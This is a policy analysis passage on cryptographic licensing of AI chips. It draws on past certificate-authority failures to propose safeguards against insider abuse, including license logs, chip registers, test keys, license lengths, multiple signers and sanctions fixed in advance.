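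The closest precedents for AI chip licenses are WoSign's backdating, which its customers had no reason to report, and the theft from DigiCert, where outsiders had no public log to search. An issuer of chip licenses could expect similar or longer delays in detection unless it designed the system from the start to detect unauthorized licenses.

Insider abuse should be easier to notice with chip licenses than with certificates. A spy may need only one false certificate to read a victim's email, but a single AI chip is of limited use for training a powerful model. Petrie's 2025 design aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. To defeat it, an insider would have to keep supplying licenses on that scale, and each one would be another chance for somebody to notice. False firmware would be harder to catch this way, because one person might need to sign it only once.

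### An issuer that nobody can remove

Browser makers could remove CNNIC, and eventually even Symantec, because customers could buy certificates from another CA. Chip owners would have no such alternative if every chip of a given model accepted licenses from only one issuer. Cutting off that issuer would stop honest owners' chips as their licenses ran out.

A sole issuer could therefore keep its role after conduct that would get a CA removed from a root store. The government could dismiss the issuer's managers, prosecute its staff or put another organization in charge of its systems, but it could not make chips stop accepting the issuer's signatures until a replacement was ready.

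A sole issuer could also do harm by refusing to sign. An employee who blocked renewals could idle a company's data center, and might demand money to resume them. Petrie considers an attacker who permanently disables the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup protects the owners from a shutdown but gives another group a copy to guard. A CA that loses its key does far less harm, because its customers can get certificates elsewhere.

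### Revocation without a connection

Browser makers blocked MCS's certificate within days by sending browsers a new list, which could not have reached a computer that never went online. Petrie writes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. In his design, the chip therefore stops unless it keeps receiving permission, so the regulator can withdraw permission by not renewing it.

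This works well when the regulator discovers that an owner has lost some chips. It works less well against an insider, who can keep signing renewals until someone notices. Even after the regulator locks the insider out, the licenses already delivered stay valid until they expire.

How long that takes depends on the design. A license for a fixed number of cycles is not used up while the chip is idle, so under the 2024 design a smuggler could store a supply for later. To limit stockpiling by ordinary owners, Petrie suggests that the regulator could require evidence from the chip that it has used its old licenses before issuing more. An insider would skip that check and could sign several years' worth of licenses in an afternoon.

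The regulator could respond by replacing its public key in new firmware, but the smuggler would not install it. Petrie notes the same problem with security flaws, which remain unpatched on any chip whose owner stops updating it.

Nonces would limit the damage better. Each license is tied to a random number that the chip has just generated, so an insider can't prepare licenses in advance, and the supply ends soon after the insider loses access. However, the 2025 design fixes the issuer's public key in the circuits, so the regulator could not replace a stolen key in chips it has already licensed. Petrie therefore suggests giving different batches of chips different keys.

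### Finding 500 false licenses among four million

Suppose a regulator licenses one million chips for 90 days at a time and spot-checks the licenses. Each chip needs about 4.06 licenses a year (365 ÷ 90), so the issuer signs about 4.1 million a year, or roughly 11,000 a day.

If an insider adds 500 false licenses over a year and reviewers examine a random 1 percent of all licenses, each false license has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 500 are left out is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 percent, so the sample has a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one. If the insider adds only 50, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent.

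The smaller fraud is also much less useful. Fifty licenses would keep about 12 chips running for a year, and 500 would keep about 123 running. To run 10,000 chips for a year, the insider would need about 40,600 false licenses, and a 1 percent sample of licenses would contain around 400 of them.

These figures give the chance of selecting a false license, which a reviewer must then recognize as false. All 500 licenses have valid signatures because the issuer's own system signed them, and the insider would choose a normal allowance and a device ID in the right format. A reviewer who examined only the license would approve every one. Symantec's quarterly reviews had a similar weakness.

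The reviewer needs an independent register of approved chips, with each chip's owner and location. A computer could then compare every license with the register instead of a sample, because 11,000 lookups a day is easily manageable. The computer would flag any license for an unregistered chip, and any chip that received many more than four licenses in a year. The regulator could act the same day instead of waiting for an annual review, by which time most of the false licenses would have expired.

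Parts of such a register may exist before any licensing system does. Huizenga's text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported AI chip's location and current user. CNAS also considered ownership tracking necessary for its proposal. But the record would not cover chips in the United States, so if a license were issued for a chip stolen there, there might be no record to check it against.

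A register can also be wrong. If a smuggler moves an approved chip and keeps applying for licenses under the old owner's name, the applications will still match the register. Only a location check or an inspection would reveal the move, and inspectors should arrive without warning, as Petrie recommends. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which might give owners time to prepare. Inspecting the chips behind a 1 percent sample would require about 41,000 checks a year, though one data center may hold thousands of chips, so a single visit could cover many checks.

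### A log that the chip itself requires

Petrie's papers already describe several protections against misuse of the issuer's key: signatures from more than one regulator, separate keys for batches of chips, HSMs and licenses that last only days. The other measures proposed here (the log, the separate test keys, the standby issuer and the advance sanctions) and the estimates of their costs are inferences from the certificate cases.

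A regulator can compare licenses with its register only if it sees all of them, and an insider who controls the signing system might leave false ones out of its records. Browsers solved a similar problem by rejecting certificates without log timestamps. Chips could likewise reject any license without a second signature from an independent log, showing that the license was recorded there. The firmware could check that signature offline against a stored public key.

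The log's operator would only have to record each license, not judge whether it was justified. An insider could still submit a false license, but it would appear in the log beside the genuine ones. Software must compare the entries with the register every day, because Fina's certificates were in public logs for 18 months without anyone raising an alarm. The organization that keeps the register should not employ the people who sign licenses, or one insider could falsify both a license and the register.

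Secrecy would be harder to manage for chip licenses than for website certificates. A public list of licenses could show competitors how many chips a company runs, and help thieves or foreign militaries find the chips. The log could be open only to the regulator and a separate oversight body. The operator could still publish its top hash each day, which would let outsiders detect later changes without reading any entry. But independent researchers such as Andrew Ayer could not search it, so the oversight body would need enough staff and independence to do that work itself.

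Logging would also add a point of failure, because no chip could renew its license while the log was down. A chip could instead accept a signature from any of several logs, similar to how Chrome's policy spreads certificates over logs with different operators. The number of licenses could also become a problem under the 2025 design, where each security block needs its own license. With 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses a day for each block, a million chips would need two billion licenses a day. The log could record one entry for each chip's batch of licenses rather than one for each license.

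The firmware key needs the same treatment. A chipmaker releases few firmware versions, so it could log each one and have outside experts examine it before chips accept it.

### Test keys that production chips reject

Engineers who build a licensing system will need to test it. Like the testers at Symantec and Fina, they may find it easiest to use the real system, with whatever device ID is at hand.

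Signing test licenses with a separate key would make them harmless, provided that ordinary chips do not accept that key. Engineers would need a small number of special chips that accept it. These chips would be valuable to smugglers, because anyone with the less carefully guarded test key could run them indefinitely. The chipmaker would have to number the special chips, keep them on its own premises and destroy them after testing.

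Some faults appear only under real conditions, so the issuer may still need to test production chips occasionally. It could list a few of its own chips in the register for this purpose and have the signing software reject any other ID in a test, which it must do before signing.

The signing software and the chip should also both limit how much a single license can allow. Petrie's firmware checks that the allowance is "reasonable", but his example of an unreasonable one is a negative number. Without a firm upper limit, an insider could sign one license that lasted for the life of the chip, and counting licenses would no longer show the scale of the fraud.

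### How short a license should be

Shorter licenses limit the value of a false license and how long it works after discovery, but they also leave less time to fix an outage before licenses expire. The figures in the table are for one million chips in constant use, with renewals spread evenly and no chip renewing early.

| License length | Licenses a year | Longest use after discovery | Chips stopping each day of an outage |
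|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 million | 90 days | 11,000 |
| 30 days | 12.2 million | 30 days | 33,000 |
| 7 days | 52.1 million | 7 days | 143,000 |

Owners could avoid most stoppages by renewing before their licenses ran out. If they renewed 90-day licenses after 60 days, the issuer would have at least 30 days to repair its systems. With weekly licenses, the same practice would leave only two or three days. Petrie suggests licenses that last long enough for communication to be restored, along with emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices.

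Staff under pressure to restart a data center may skip checks when they issue emergency licenses. An issuer that creates a special procedure for outages should log and review those licenses like any others. Otherwise staff could get used to emergencies, as CrossCert's managers got used to warnings.

Short-lived licenses do not stop an undiscovered insider, who could renew a false license every week, but the renewals would leave more entries in a log.

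### A second issuer

A second issuer could serve as a backup or as a safeguard against dishonest staff, but these purposes conflict. If a chip accepts a license from either issuer, its owner has an alternative when one fails, and the government can remove an issuer that misbehaves while owners still get licenses from the other. But a dishonest employee at either issuer can then produce false licenses, just as any trusted CA can sign a certificate for any domain.

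If the chip requires signatures from two organizations, an insider at one needs an accomplice at the other to issue an unauthorized license, but an outage at either one stops all renewals. Petrie mentions a compromise in which a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two out of three, must sign each license.

Suppose each organization is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. A single issuer would be unable to license chips 1 percent of the time, and two that must both sign would be unable to about 2 percent of the time. If any two of three could sign, the figure would fall to about 0.03 percent. The government could also suspend one of the three and keep the chips running, although the remaining two would both have to sign until the suspended one was replaced.

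Requiring a second organization to sign licenses adds no check if it signs whatever the first sends, which is how two-person control failed at several CAs. Each signer would need its own copy of the register, and software that refuses any license that does not match it. The signers should also answer to different superiors.

Giving three organizations access to the register also means that more people know where the chips are. Governments that share control of a licensing system under a treaty might accept this because each could check that the others were not secretly licensing chips, but a company might not accept it if its competitors have close ties to one of those governments.

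### Sanctions fixed in advance

In the Trustwave debate, Kai Engert demanded that penalties be announced in advance. The case for doing so is even stronger for chip licenses. If a penalty interrupted a sole issuer's work, it would also harm every chip owner who depended on it, so the government would need to have a replacement issuer ready.

A law or contract could set out the main steps for responding to misuse and mistakes before the first license is issued. Suspected misuse would be reported to the oversight body within a day. A standby issuer, already tested and with its public key in every chip, would take over signing if the original issuer had concealed a false license or could not account for its records. An honest mistake that the issuer reported promptly would lead to repairs and a public explanation, but the issuer would keep its role. An issuer that expected to be replaced over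 any error would have a reason not to report one.

The standby issuer costs money even when idle, and it adds another key that an insider could misuse. Without it, though, the threat of replacement would have little effect.

Current measures leave these questions open. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce its tracking requirement or what happens to customers that don't comply. Huizenga's text would place violations under existing export control law. That law's penalties suit companies that divert chips, but they would be less useful against a government agency that had itself signed false licenses, which is a reason to give one of the keys to another agency or another country.
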